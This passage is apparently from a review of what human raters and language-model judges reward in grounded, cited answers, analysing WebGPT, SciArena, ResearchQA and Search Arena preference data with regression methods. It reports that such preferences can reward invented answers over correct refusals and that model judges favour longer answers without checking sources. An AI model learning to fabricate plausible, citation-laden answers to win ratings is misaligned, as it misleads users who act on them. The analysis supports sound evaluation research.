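Each $d$ is a standardised difference, and its coefficient $\beta$ measures how strongly that property is associated with winning, with the other properties in the model held fixed. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of measured properties as the reward, plus an intercept $\beta_0$ and an adjustment $u$ for groups.

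The properties in the model were the number of citations, how evenly they were spread across sources, and either their age or mismatches between the text and the reference list. Hou and colleagues also controlled for length in characters and for unique content, an estimate of how much of one answer's meaning is missing from the other.

**Random effects.** The term $u$ makes this a mixed-effects model. SciArena's answers come from 23 models, some of which write better answers than others. If the best model also cited few sources, a plain regression could attribute its wins to the low number of citations. A random intercept reduces this problem by giving each model its own general tendency to win. A random slope lets the effect of a property vary between groups, so length, for instance, can matter more in one subject than in another. The fitting procedure pulls the estimates for small groups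 towards the average, because a few comparisons can easily give an extreme result by chance.

Hou and colleagues started with the largest set of random effects that the data could plausibly support, then simplified it using the Akaike information criterion, which favours a close fit to the data and penalises each extra parameter. As a check, they ranked the 23 models by their random intercepts and compared the ranking with SciArena's leaderboard. The rank correlation was 0.92, so the intercepts seem to capture general quality.

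**Change in win rate.** Logistic coefficients are hard to interpret, so the results are in percentage points. With a coefficient of 0.2, a one-unit increase in a factor raises a 50% chance of winning to about 55%, but a 90% chance only to about 91.7%. The average marginal effect averages these changes across the data. In SciArena, for example, an increase of one standard deviation in citations was associated with a 3.5-point lower win rate among human raters.

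The size of a standard deviation depends on the dataset. One standard deviation might be two citations in a dataset where most answers have similar numbers of citations, and ten in a dataset where the numbers vary more. The same effect per standard deviation would then be five times as large per citation in the first dataset.

The error margins for people and model judges aren't fully comparable either. Each model judge compared every pair in both orders, which gives 24,498 judgments for SciArena. The final statistical models include the order of presentation but no term for the pair, so they treat the two judgments as independent evidence. If a judge always picks the same answer in both orders, the second judgment adds no information, and the confidence interval would be about 30% too narrow.

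### Separating properties that rise together

Longer answers usually contain more facts. Oh and colleagues found that length, number of facts and helpfulness were highly correlated in document-based question answering, although they measured this on answers from three models rather than on the answers that WebGPT's raters compared. PROFILE scores each factor separately, so its scores don't show which of these correlated factors mattered to the rater.

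Suppose raters care only about the number of facts, and the factor score for number of facts is 0.50. If the longer answer has more facts in 90% of pairs, and length has no other connection to the choice, length gets a score of 0.40. These raters would be just as happy with the same facts in fewer words, but a reader of the two scores would conclude that they like long answers.

A regression with both properties can separate their effects by using the 10% of pairs in which the shorter answer has more facts. With enough such pairs, the estimated effect of length would be close to zero. But the more strongly two properties are correlated, the fewer informative pairs there are. The variance inflation factor measures this problem and equals $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of one property's variation that the others predict. For two properties with a correlation of 0.95, it is about 10,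 which makes the standard errors about three times as large. Hou and colleagues report values below 2 for all their properties, so overlap is not a serious problem in their data. It might well be serious in a regression that included PROFILE's length, number of facts and helpfulness together.

Regression also can't control for a property that nobody measured. The citation models contain no measure of faithfulness, correctness or completeness. If answers with more citations also make more unsupported claims, and raters penalise those claims, the regression will attribute some of the penalty to the number of citations. The control for unique content doesn't solve this, because it compares the two answers with each other and not with their sources.

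In ResearchQA, the usable comparisons are all between the same two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash, and the regression on human votes has no term for which model wrote which answer. If one model writes both longer and better answers, the regression can overestimate the effect of length. The estimated effect of length on human votes was 21 points in ResearchQA but indistinguishable from zero in SciArena. Hou and colleagues suggest that differences in raters, procedures and answers explain this gap, and the missing term might also contribute.

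Another assumption is that each property has a straight-line effect on the log-odds of winning. But raters may want more detail only up to a point. If extra length helps short answers as much as it hurts long ones, the estimated effect could be zero even though length matters in nearly every pair. PROFILE can miss the same pattern, because concordant and discordant pairs cancel. Hou and colleagues tested whether the effect of citation diversity depends on length, and found a significant interaction in only one of their ten final models.

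PROFILE has another difficulty when the agent is a model, because GPT-4o extracts most of the factors and is also one of the eight models that Oh and colleagues study. If GPT-4o mistakes a confident answer for a receptive one, it may make the same mistake when judging which answer is better. Its choices would then match its own measurements of receptiveness more closely than they match receptiveness itself.

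### Changing one property at a time

A factor score or regression coefficient describes an association between a property and a preference. To show that the property causes the preference, a researcher has to change it and keep everything else the same. In the railway example, the researcher could delete the invented sentence from answer A and show each version to a different group of raters. If A wins less often without the sentence, the sentence was helping it. Deleting the sentence also shortens the answer, so the researcher would need a third version with a supported sentence of the same length in its place.

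Hou and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their model judges. They randomly picked one answer from each ResearchQA pair and altered its reference list, for example by changing the publication years or shuffling the words in the titles. The text of the answer stayed the same, so any consistent shift in preference had to come from the altered references. All four judges became less likely to choose the altered answer in most conditions. But a shuffled title is both wrong and strange to read, and the test can't separate the effects of the two. The experiment involved no human raters.

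A factor that correlates with preference without causing it can still matter for training. If the longer answer usually wins because it contains more facts, a reward model trained on those preference labels can learn to reward length instead of facts.

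## What raters reward in a grounded answer

In the WebGPT comparisons, the factor most closely linked to winning is whether an answer addresses the core question. The table gives the human factor scores that Oh and colleagues calculated for these pairs, and how often the answer with more of each factor won, as converted from its score.

| Factor | Human factor score | Wins for the answer with more of it |
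|---|---|---|
| Receptiveness | 0.362 | 68% |
| Length | 0.092 | 55% |
| Helpfulness | 0.085 | 54% |
| Number of facts | 0.072 | 54% |
| Coherence | 0.067 | 53% |
| Fluency | 0.043 | 52% |
| Misinformation | -0.002 | 50% |
| Off-focus | -0.023 | 49% |
| Novel words | -0.053 | 47% |
| Hallucination | -0.139 | 43% |

The last column assumes that the scores exclude all ties, so the answer with more of a factor won $(1 + \text{score})/2$ of the comparisons. On that assumption, when only one of two answers addressed the question, it won about 68% of the time, and the answer with the higher share of unsupported facts won about 43% of the time. If the scores instead count pairs with equal amounts of a factor as ties, the true percentages are further from 50%, so 68% is a minimum.

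Ranked by absolute value, these scores follow almost the same order as the priorities in WebGPT's rating instructions. The exception is that receptiveness (0.362) ranks above hallucination (0.139), whereas the instructions put unsupported information first.

This doesn't prove that raters ignored the instruction to put support first. Hallucination is measured as the share of facts that are unsupported, so adding six supported facts to answer A in the railway example would lower its figure from 33% to 11%, even though the invented fact would still be there. A pair of answers with 5% and 6% unsupported facts also counts as much as a pair with 0% and 100%. Only pairs in which the more receptive answer is also the less faithful one could show which criterion raters put first, and the factor scores don't separate those pairs out.

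Raters penalised unsupported facts more in document-based question answering than in the other two tasks that Oh and colleagues studied. The hallucination score was -0.074 for answers to Reddit questions about academic life and -0.037 for summaries of Reddit posts. Length mattered less in document-based question answering (0.092) than in the Reddit answers (0.151) or the summaries (0.257).

### A second measure of faithfulness

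It is unclear which text GPT-4o used to check for hallucinations in PROFILE. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. They used QAFactEval, an automatic measure of faithfulness, to score WebGPT's answers against the evidence WebGPT had retrieved. Raters preferred the answer with the higher score in 54% of 1,923 pairs of model-written answers, and in 50% of 637 pairs of a model's answer and a person's.

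QAFactEval does measure something that raters recognise. When WebGPT's raters judged factuality alone, it picked the same answer as they did in 69% of 149 pairs. Suppose it is equally accurate on the larger set and its mistakes are unrelated to the overall vote. If the answer that raters consider more factual wins a share $x$ of the pairs, then

$$0.69x + 0.31(1 - x) = 0.54,$$

which gives $x \approx 0.61$. This is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that raters did reward support, and that other properties often outweighed it.

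Xu, Song and colleagues also trained a small model to predict WebGPT's votes, and it did about as well without the evidence as with it. On pairs of model-written answers, it was right 61% of the time with the evidence and 59% without it. On pairs that included a person's answer, the evidence lowered its accuracy from 62% to 60%. The model had only 176 million parameters, so it may have been too weak to check claims against a long text.

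### Completeness

PROFILE's WebGPT scores reflect completeness only through proxies. The closest are length and number of facts, but both also increase when a model invents something. In the railway example, the invented sentence about payment adds seven words and one fact to answer A. Helpfulness is a worse proxy, because it measures the share of facts that are useful but not strictly necessary. The refund deadline is arguably necessary, so adding it lowers that share.

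Raters' own explanations are more direct evidence. Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare pairs of answers to recent Reddit questions. Each pair contained either two human answers or one human answer and one from GPT-3. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and justified their choice in a paragraph. The researchers then compared 50 of these justifications with 50 from WebGPT's raters, all for pairs with one human answer and one model answer.

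The experts mentioned factuality in 36 justifications, and WebGPT's raters mentioned it in 20. Completeness was decisive in 12 of the experts' justifications and 6 of the raters'. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups. WebGPT's raters were much more likely than the experts to base their choice on conciseness or specific detail, both of which are easier to judge without knowing the subject.

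The gap in completeness is weak evidence because a difference of 12 to 6 could easily arise by chance with 50 justifications per group. The gap in factuality is too large to arise easily by chance, but the experts wrote about three times as much, so they had more room to mention factuality. The two groups also judged different questions, with answers from different models.

The groups also checked factuality differently. WebGPT's raters could look at evidence documents and, according to Xu, Song and colleagues, generally judged factuality by whether those documents supported a statement. The experts received only the question and the two answers, so they had to rely on their knowledge of the field. Their comments on factuality are therefore about correctness, while the raters' are closer to faithfulness.

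The same difference affects completeness. When comparing answers to why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides, an expert preferred the one that covered hormones and environmental factors to the one that gave a single theory, and pointed out that both had left out genetics. In document-based question answering, omitting genetics would make an answer incomplete only if the document mentioned it. If the document didn't, a model that added genetics from memory would be less faithful.

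Experts chose the longer answer in 68% of pairs, while WebGPT's raters chose it in 57% of the pairs of model-written answers. This fits with experts valuing completeness more, although length is a crude measure of completeness. When WebGPT's raters compared a model's answer with a person's, they rated the longer one more factual 57% of the time, but the shorter one more coherent 62% of the time.

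Even two experts in the same field agreed on only about 80% of pairs. Xu, Song and colleagues attribute the disagreements to how much weight each expert gave each property. An expert who puts completeness first can read the same two answers as carefully as one who puts ease of understanding first and still choose differently.

### Nine rubrics in one model

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested completeness alongside other properties. They assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers from three existing collections. Most of the source material is from SHP-2, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. It treats a later comment as preferred to an earlier one if the later comment has a higher score despite having less time to collect votes. The other sources are Chatbot Arena, where people chat with two models and pick the better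 reply, and the data from Xu, Song and colleagues.

For a sample of 5,074 pairs, they scored both answers on nine rubrics and trained a logistic regression on the differences.

| Rubric | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.591 |
| Completeness | 0.407 |
| Conciseness | 0.175 |
| Use of examples | 0.121 |
| Fluency | 0.092 |
| Factuality | 0.052 |
| Specificity | 0.042 |
| Grammar | -0.038 |
| Relevance | -0.308 |

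Most rubrics use a scale from 1 to 5. If the weights apply directly to those scales, a one-point lead in completeness alone gives an answer about a 60% chance of winning, compared with about 64% for coherence and only about 51% for factuality.

The negative weight for relevance seems to contradict the high score for receptiveness in PROFILE. Jahan and colleagues suggest that very detailed answers may score well on relevance and still lose. Another likely reason is that the rubrics overlap: an answer that misses the question usually also scores badly on completeness, so the regression can account for its loss without using relevance. If an answer trails by one point on relevance, completeness and coherence, the combined gap is $0.591 + 0.407 - 0.308 = 0.69$, and the other answer wins about 67% of the time. The model therefore still penalises off-topic answers in most cases.

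The low weight for factuality also needs careful interpretation. An automatic tool scored the claims for accuracy, and its mistakes would tend to lower the weight. Forum voters may also miss false claims or be unable to check them.

These results provide little evidence about faithfulness, because the rubrics did not involve checking the answers against documents. Completeness here means covering everything the question asks, whether or not any document contains it. Of the preferences discussed so far, only WebGPT's came with evidence for the raters to read. Many of the pairs that Jahan and colleagues took from Xu, Song and colleagues appear to be WebGPT comparisons, but the analysis leaves out the references that accompanied them.

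### Model judges on the same preferences

Jahan and colleagues compared their regression with three model judges, which were given the question and both answers but no documents. The regression matched the human label on 68.3% of test pairs. GPT-4o (2024) matched it on 69.4%, Llama-4 Scout (2025) on 68.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) on 68.3%. Giving GPT-4o definitions of the nine rubrics raised its score only to 69.8%.

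The paper gives two sizes for the test set, 1,416 pairs and 15% of 5,074 (about 760). The judges' error counts fit the larger figure. Even at that size, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so these results don't establish which method is best. The regression also depends on language models, which scored several of its rubrics.

The judges also went through four tests of consistency:

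- **Order.** Swapping the two answers lowered accuracy by 2.0 points for Gemini and 1.7 for Llama, and raised it by 0.5 for GPT-4o. Accuracy can hide a strong order effect, though. A judge that always chose the first answer would score about 50% both before and after the swap if the preferred answers were evenly split between the two positions.
- **Transitivity.** A judge that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. GPT-4o broke this rule in 4.7% of cases, Llama in 12.2% and Gemini in 15.3%. Random choices would break it in at least 25%. The regression can't break it, because it effectively gives each answer a single score.
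- **Length.** GPT-4o disagreed with people on 419 pairs, and in 248 of them (59%) it chose the longer answer. The share was 57% for Gemini and 54% for Llama. If people themselves usually prefer the longer answer, errors unrelated to length would mostly favour the shorter one, so these shares may understate the bias.
- **Altered wording.** Replacing words with synonyms reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.6% in relative terms, and changing individual characters reduced it by 10.7%. The labels still came from people who had seen the original text. Some of the drop after the character changes may therefore be reasonable, since people might also like an answer less if it had spelling mistakes.

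### Do people dislike an honest "I don't know"?

None of the preferences above isolates the choice between correctly refusing to answer and inventing an answer. The closest evidence comes from general conversation. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, analysed about 5,200 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena. They had GPT-4-Turbo score every reply on 29 properties, from politeness to severe errors, then used a regression to estimate how often a reply would win if it did better on one property and matched the other reply on the rest.

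A reply that avoided severe errors had a 63% chance of being preferred by people. People showed almost no preference for replies with fewer moderate errors (52%) or minor errors (49%). When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, the figures for severe, moderate and minor errors were 76%, 58% and 50%, respectively.

Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors, but GPT-4-Turbo both identified the errors and judged the replies, the same problem as with GPT-4o in PROFILE. Among the other 31 models, the highest figure for severe errors was 65%, close to the human figure. The results also don't show whether people missed errors or noticed them and didn't mind.

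People disliked replies in which a model admitted its limits. Li and colleagues give their main results for nine groups of conversations, including advice, factual knowledge and unsafe requests, and admitting limits was among people's three least preferred properties in all nine. It was among GPT-4-Turbo's three least preferred in only two.

We can't assume that people would react the same way to a correct "the document does not say". GPT-4-Turbo scored replies for admitting limits without seeing the user's question, so its scores don't distinguish a model that lacked the information from one that could have helped but refused. A user who asked for a poem, for example, has good reason to be annoyed by a reply about the limits of language models.

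*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), a newer comparison, has a similar limitation. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured replies that fulfil sensitive requests less than people did, by about four percentage points, while other models were closer to people. This result concerns safety refusals, where the model may well know the answer.

### When receptiveness penalises a correct answer

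Rewarding receptiveness may penalise a model for correctly declining to answer, depending on how one defines receptiveness. Oh and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question and the response, but not the references, and asked it to identify the core question and decide whether the response "clearly serves as the proper answer".

Answer C in the railway example, "The document does not say how to get a refund," is wrong for the full passage but right once the sentence about the account is removed. GPT-4o would have the same input in both cases, so it has no basis for labelling them differently. Labelling both "no" would penalise the correct answer for the shortened passage, while labelling both "yes" would credit the false refusal for the full one. The accuracy check on ordinary WebGPT examples provides little evidence about such cases.

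The WebGPT scores give a rough idea of how large the penalty for a correct refusal could be. In the Bradley-Terry model, the 68% win rate for the more receptive answer corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.76, and the 57% win rate for the answer with fewer unsupported facts corresponds to about 0.28. If these effects add up and a correct refusal counts as unreceptive, an invented answer gains 0.76 for receptiveness and loses 0.28 for its unsupported claims. With a net gap of 0.48, it beats the refusal about 62% of the time. If a correct refusal counts as receptive, the refusal wins about 57% of the time.

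Real effects don't simply add up, and an entirely invented answer would probably lose more than 0.28, because the answers in most WebGPT pairs differ far less in how well they are supported. Still, the calculation shows that changing only the definition of receptiveness can reverse which answer is preferred.

Raters also lose nothing if an answer is wrong, whereas a traveller who follows an invented procedure may lose the price of the ticket. To the rater, the invented procedure looks useful and the answer beside it looks like a failure.

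### What rating instructions can change

The simplest remedy is to define receptiveness relative to the document. Raters would first decide whether the document contains the answer. A receptive response has to give the answer if it is there and say that it is missing if it isn't. The rule that Xu, Bansal and colleagues used in *Does Context Matter?* has the same effect, since only an unjustified refusal loses automatically.

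Existing rating instructions differ widely in how they would treat a correct refusal. GopherCite's raters could mark an answer as supported only if a quote convinced them that it was true. No short quote can show that a whole document lacks something, so a correct refusal would usually fail this test. An invented answer with an irrelevant quote would fail too, so raters would have to choose between the two on other grounds. QA-Feedback's workers marked three kinds of error, and a correct refusal contains none of them, so their scheme would treat it more favourably. The project never tested this on passages that lacked the answer.

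Instructions can also distinguish better refusals from worse ones. The shortened railway passage still gives the deadline, so a model could reply, "The document does not explain how to claim a refund, but it says you can claim until one hour before departure." This reply is as faithful as answer C and more complete, and the traveller can act on it. If raters only compare bare refusals with full answers, a model can't learn from their votes to write this kind of reply.

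It is unclear how much instructions would change people's choices. WebGPT's priorities closely match its factor scores, which suggests that raters follow instructions to some extent, although they might have had similar priorities anyway. In the preprint of the PROFILE study, Oh and colleagues tested the effect of instructions on models that judge summaries. They added a note to the prompt about a factor on which the model and people differed. Agreement with people rose from 52.9% to 57.8% for one model and from 65.1% to 66.4% for another. Each model judged 200 pairs, so the gains amount to about ten pairs and three pairs, and they come from models rather than human raters.

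Even with clear instructions, the rater has to read the whole text to confirm that the answer is missing. Researchers can avoid this by removing the relevant passage, as Franzone and colleagues did with their legal questions. The rater then knows that declining is correct and only has to judge how well each response does it.

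## How citations affect raters and model judges

A citation shows raters where to check a claim, so it could save them much of the reading needed to check a grounded answer. Raters who don't open the citation don't get this benefit, but its presence may still make the answer look better to them. Estimates of this effect differ between votes from researchers and votes from the general public.

### Two sets of votes by researchers

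*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website of the same name where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and choose between two answers with citations. A search system passes the same 30 extracts and abstracts to two randomly chosen models. The site shows both answers as plain text with citations such as "Li et al. 2025", because bold type and bullet points might influence the vote. The 102 researchers who provided the initial votes had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. A second expert agreed with the first on 82% of 400 sampled pairs. Researchers who judged a pair again at least two weeks later made the same choice 94% of the time.

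The second dataset comes from *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which generated questions from survey articles. Thirty-one annotators, nearly all PhD students, compared answers by GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and agreed with each other 84% of the time. The answers use numbered citations with a reference list at the end, so a rater can see whether the numbers match the list.

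Hou and colleagues found only these two datasets suitable for their regression, which needed pairs of cited answers with a clear human preference. Both answers in each SciArena pair have at least one citation, so those results don't show whether researchers prefer a cited answer to an uncited one.

### More sources, fewer repeats

The analysis separates the number of citations from their diversity. Diversity is the Shannon entropy of the citations,

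$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. Eight citations to eight different sources give a diversity of 3. If five of the eight go to one source and the other three go to one source each, diversity falls to about 1.55. Citing all eight sources twice doubles the number of citations but leaves diversity at 3.

On SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's win rate by 1.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.5), while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points (1.8 to 5.3). On ResearchQA, diversity raised the win rate by 11.7 points (5.3 to 18.0) and the number of citations lowered it by 6.5 (almost zero to 12.9). The effect of diversity is therefore fairly certain on ResearchQA and borderline on SciArena, and the reverse is true for the number of citations.

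Hou and colleagues conclude that people prefer more diverse citations but fewer of them. The preference for fewer citations comes from a regression that holds diversity fixed, so it mostly reflects answers that cite the same sources more often. Adding a new source usually raises both the number and the diversity of citations. If the two effects add up, an answer one standard deviation ahead on both would win about 1.8 points less often on SciArena but about 5 points more often on ResearchQA.

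Diversity also grows more slowly as the number of sources increases. Going from two equally cited sources to four adds 1 to diversity, as does going from 16 to 32, but the second step takes at least 16 more citations. The same preferences could therefore favour adding a fourth source but disfavour adding a thirtieth.

Repeated citations may make an answer harder to read. The control for length could also contribute, because Hou and colleagues measure length in characters. If that count includes the citations, an answer with more citations has less room for explanation than an equally long answer with fewer.

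On ResearchQA, people also penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list, such as a "[7]" with no seventh entry. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches lowered the win rate by 10.1 points. A rater can spot this error without opening a source. As with length, though, the estimate could be too large, because the regression doesn't account for which of the two models wrote each answer.

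The age of the cited papers had no clear effect on people's choices.

### Judges that can't open the sources

Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four open-weight models: Llama 3.3 and Skywork-Critic from 2024, and Gemma 3 and Qwen3 from 2025. Only Skywork-Critic was trained specifically to judge answers. The human raters could look up the cited sources, but the models received only the question and the two answers. The researchers still instructed the models to consider "appropriate use of citations".

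The table gives the change in win rate, in percentage points, for an increase of one standard deviation in each property. An asterisk marks effects that are significant at the 5% level.

| Dataset and property | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SciArena** | | | | | |
| Citation diversity | +1.8* | +7.5* | +5.2* | +6.2* | +7.0* |
| Number of citations | -3.5* | -2.1* | +1.4 | -0.4 | -12.8* |
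| Age of citations | +0.7 | -0.4 | -0.4 | -0.5 | -0.6 |
| Length | -1.2 | +10.1* | +11.1* | +9.4* | 0.0 |
| Unique content | +4.2* | +11.3* | +13.5* | +18.0* | +9.2* |
| **ResearchQA** | | | | | |
| Citation diversity | +11.7* | +7.8* | +8.8* | +4.4 | +0.3 |
| Number of citations | -6.5* | +0.7 | +1.5 | -0.7 | -2.3 |
| Mismatched citations | -10.1* | +0.1 | -2.3 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| Length | +21.4* | +9.1* | +11.2* | +5.9* | +2.0 |
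| Unique content | -0.2 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +7.2* | +0.7 |

On SciArena, all four judges favoured diverse citations more strongly than people did. The judges differed from one another much more on the number of citations. Skywork's penalty was over three times as large as people's, while Gemma and Qwen showed no clear preference. Replacing one judge with another could therefore change how a model trained on their labels learns to cite, even if both judges agreed with people equally often.

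Three of the judges also favoured longer answers on SciArena, where people had no clear preference about length. Hou and colleagues suggest that Skywork may be the exception because it was trained as a judge. That is plausible, but a single model is weak evidence.

None of the judges clearly penalised mismatched citations on ResearchQA. The mismatch is visible in the answer itself, so lack of access to the sources can't explain this. The judges may not have checked the numbers against the list, or may have detected the errors but given them little weight. The size of the gap between people and models is uncertain with only 169 pairs, and Gemma's confidence interval (-6.0 to +1.3) overlaps with the human one (-17.0 to -3.2).

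Changing the judge prompt made little difference. On SciArena, Hou and colleagues told the model judges not to let length influence their evaluation, and 97% to 99% of the judges' choices stayed the same. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering left 84% to 95% unchanged.

### Altered reference lists

Hou and colleagues' experiment with altered references tested the judges more directly, using four kinds of change.

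All four judges favoured an answer less when its citations had future publication years, wrong past years or titles with shuffled words, with drops of 5.9 to 20.1 points. In pairs where a judge had originally preferred the same answer in both presentation orders, shuffling the words in that answer's cited titles made the judge switch in at least one order 36% to 46% of the time. Wrong past years did so 37% to 67% of the time.

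For every judge, wrong past years had a larger effect than future years, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. This is surprising because a future date is obviously impossible. One possible reason is that a random past year can make a source look outdated or place it before its subject existed, as with a paper on language model prompting dated 1995. The judges may also have remembered the real dates of some papers. Neither explanation requires them to check whether the paper supports the claim.

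In the fourth test, the researchers swapped the web links within a reference list, so titles led to the wrong papers. This lowered preference by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was statistically significant only for Gemma and Skywork. A person would soon notice the problem by clicking a link, but a judge that can't open links has to infer it from the address. The judges reacted least to this error, the only one that stops a reader from finding the source, and most to errors that change how a reference looks.

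### Why the public seems to like more citations

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let anyone put a question to two anonymous models with web search and vote for the better answer. They collected 12,652 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model that included differences between the answers, and found that users favoured answers with more citations. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar analysis on SciArena's votes.

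| Property | Search Arena coefficient | SciArena coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | -0.154, including contradicting ones |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

If one unit is about one standard deviation, a coefficient of 0.209 raises an even chance of winning to about 55%, while 0.039 raises it only to about 51%.

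For about 780 Search Arena conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and labelled whether each cited web page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The positive coefficient for irrelevant citations was almost as large as the one for supporting citations, and contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence users.

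Search Arena's result for irrelevant citations has two weaknesses. First, every extra citation in this analysis comes with an extra claim. Adding two unsupported claims to an answer with ten supported ones gives users more material, and they may like that material rather than the citations. Second, Miroyan and colleagues describe no control for length in this estimate, although length had a larger coefficient. The equal coefficients are still worrying because they suggest that users didn't distinguish between good and bad citations.

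Second, the labels don't cover every kind of failure. The labelling prompt offered three options: the page supports the claim, contradicts it or is completely irrelevant to it. A claim that goes slightly beyond a relevant page fits none of these. Miroyan and colleagues found that the "irrelevant" group included such claims, as well as tangential sources and invented connections. Users could miss some of these errors even if they opened the page.

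**Controls.** Zhao and colleagues found that the number of citations had a small positive effect on SciArena, whereas Hou and colleagues found a negative one. The two analyses share some votes, but Zhao and colleagues' also includes later votes and more models. The results probably differ mainly because Hou and colleagues hold diversity, length and unique content fixed. Their estimate mostly captures the effect of repeated citations, while a simple count also captures the benefit of additional sources. Part of Search Arena's effect might disappear with the same controls.

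SciArena gives every model the same extracts, but each Search Arena system runs its own search, so more citations can be a sign of a more thorough search. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, for example, had a win rate of 63.9% with a large amount of search material and 57.6% with a medium amount. Users may have preferred the better information rather than the citations.

Raters' expertise could explain why bad citations lowered an answer's chances of being preferred on SciArena but not on Search Arena. Researchers may recognise a cited paper and know whether it fits the claim, while a member of the public comparing products has less basis for judging. Differences in search quality don't readily explain the result. The evidence for expertise is indirect, however, because the two projects also used different labelling models and different kinds of question.

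Within Search Arena, the effect of the number of citations also seems to depend on the type of question. The effect was largest for requests for analysis and was not significant for requests for practical guidance, such as help with debugging. Users can often test practical advice by trying it, so they may have less need to judge it by its sources.

**Access to sources.** Raters could look up the sources in all three projects, and Search Arena's citations were clickable, so access alone doesn't explain the difference. Raters may have checked sources more in some projects than in others, but votes don't show whether a rater opened a source.

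Careless voting is also an unlikely explanation. Experts agreed with Search Arena's users on only 68% of a small sample without ties, compared with 82% agreement between researchers on SciArena. But random votes would pull the coefficients towards zero, and Search Arena's are larger than SciArena's.

### Useful-looking answers in 2023

Researchers were concerned about convincing answers with poor citations before these datasets appeared. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested four commercial systems on 1,450 queries in February and March 2023. Its 34 annotators rated how helpful and informative each answer seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5, before they checked its citations, so the ratings describe how useful the unverified answers seemed.

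| System | Citations that supported their sentence | Sentences fully supported by citations | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |

Across the systems, perceived usefulness correlated at -0.96 with the share of citations that supported their sentence. Raters found YouChat the most useful, although its citations fully supported only about one sentence in nine. But the correlation covers only four systems, whose average usefulness ratings differ by at most 0.28 points. Four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would give a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, 4% of the time.

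Liu and colleagues suggest that the correlation arose because some systems copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which made their citations accurate but their answers less relevant. It therefore doesn't mean that people liked bad citations. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution that its sources supported but that didn't answer the question. Raters had good reason to mark that answer down, just as WebGPT's raters favoured receptive answers.

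These systems are now several years old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current products. Researchers voting more recently in SciArena also showed the opposite pattern, favouring supporting citations. The study's more lasting lesson is that we can't infer from a high usefulness rating that the citations are accurate.

### What an unopened citation tells a rater

Suppose answer A in the railway example includes a citation: "The money arrives within five working days [1]." The reference list correctly identifies source 1 as the railway company's terms. A rater who doesn't open the source can confirm that the entry exists, its title is relevant and its date is plausible. The citation passes all three checks, but the cited passage contains nothing about when the money arrives.

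An unopened citation shows which document the model attached to a claim, but not whether the document supports it. It can still be weak evidence of support if the system's citations are usually right. In the 2023 study, about three quarters of citations supported their sentence on average, but the figure ranged from 64% to 90% between systems. A rater comparing anonymous answers doesn't know how accurate each system's citations are.

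If every sentence has a citation, answer A has two and answer B has one. A rater who takes citations as a sign of quality would credit A for its invented sentence. Diversity wouldn't help, because both answers cite a single document and so have a diversity of zero. Hou and colleagues' findings on diversity apply only when answers can draw on several sources.

**Citation rubrics.** Hou and colleagues argue that instructions for raters often leave the criteria too vague, and they recommend explicit rubrics for citations. Yifei and colleagues generated rubrics that include questions such as whether an answer cites a particular paper linking endometriosis to cardiovascular risk. The best system they tested, Perplexity's deep research tool, fully met only about 11% of the citation items. These items can show that an answer omits an important paper, but an answer could cite the paper and still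 misreport it. To catch that, a rubric would need a separate question about whether the source supports the claim.

Rubrics that reward only what an answer includes also favour long answers. When Yifei and colleagues removed a 250-word length guideline, the deep research tool's answers grew from about 270 words to 1,430, and its overall rubric score rose from 76% to 85%. Researchers in the earlier comparisons might not have preferred the longer answers.

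**Source previews.** Hou and colleagues also suggest a reading tool that shows raters the relevant passage from each source, much as GopherCite's quotes did. For answer A, a preview would show the rules on refunds and no sentence about payment, so the rater could see that the payment claim was invented without searching the whole document. But the preview has to include enough context, and letting the answering model choose it would bring back WebGPT's problem of selective evidence.

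Hou and colleagues also propose giving model judges access to the cited documents. Better instructions alone may not be enough, since the judges' choices changed little when the prompt told them to ignore length. But judges with access might still not check the sources, since these judges gave little weight to mismatches they could already see.

Hou and colleagues didn't test any of these remedies, but they suggest using the same kind of regression to see whether a new procedure changes what raters and judges reward. The swapped links are a more direct test for model judges. A judge that opens the sources should deduct much more than 2 to 4 points from an answer whose links lead to the wrong papers.

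## Models as judges of grounded answers

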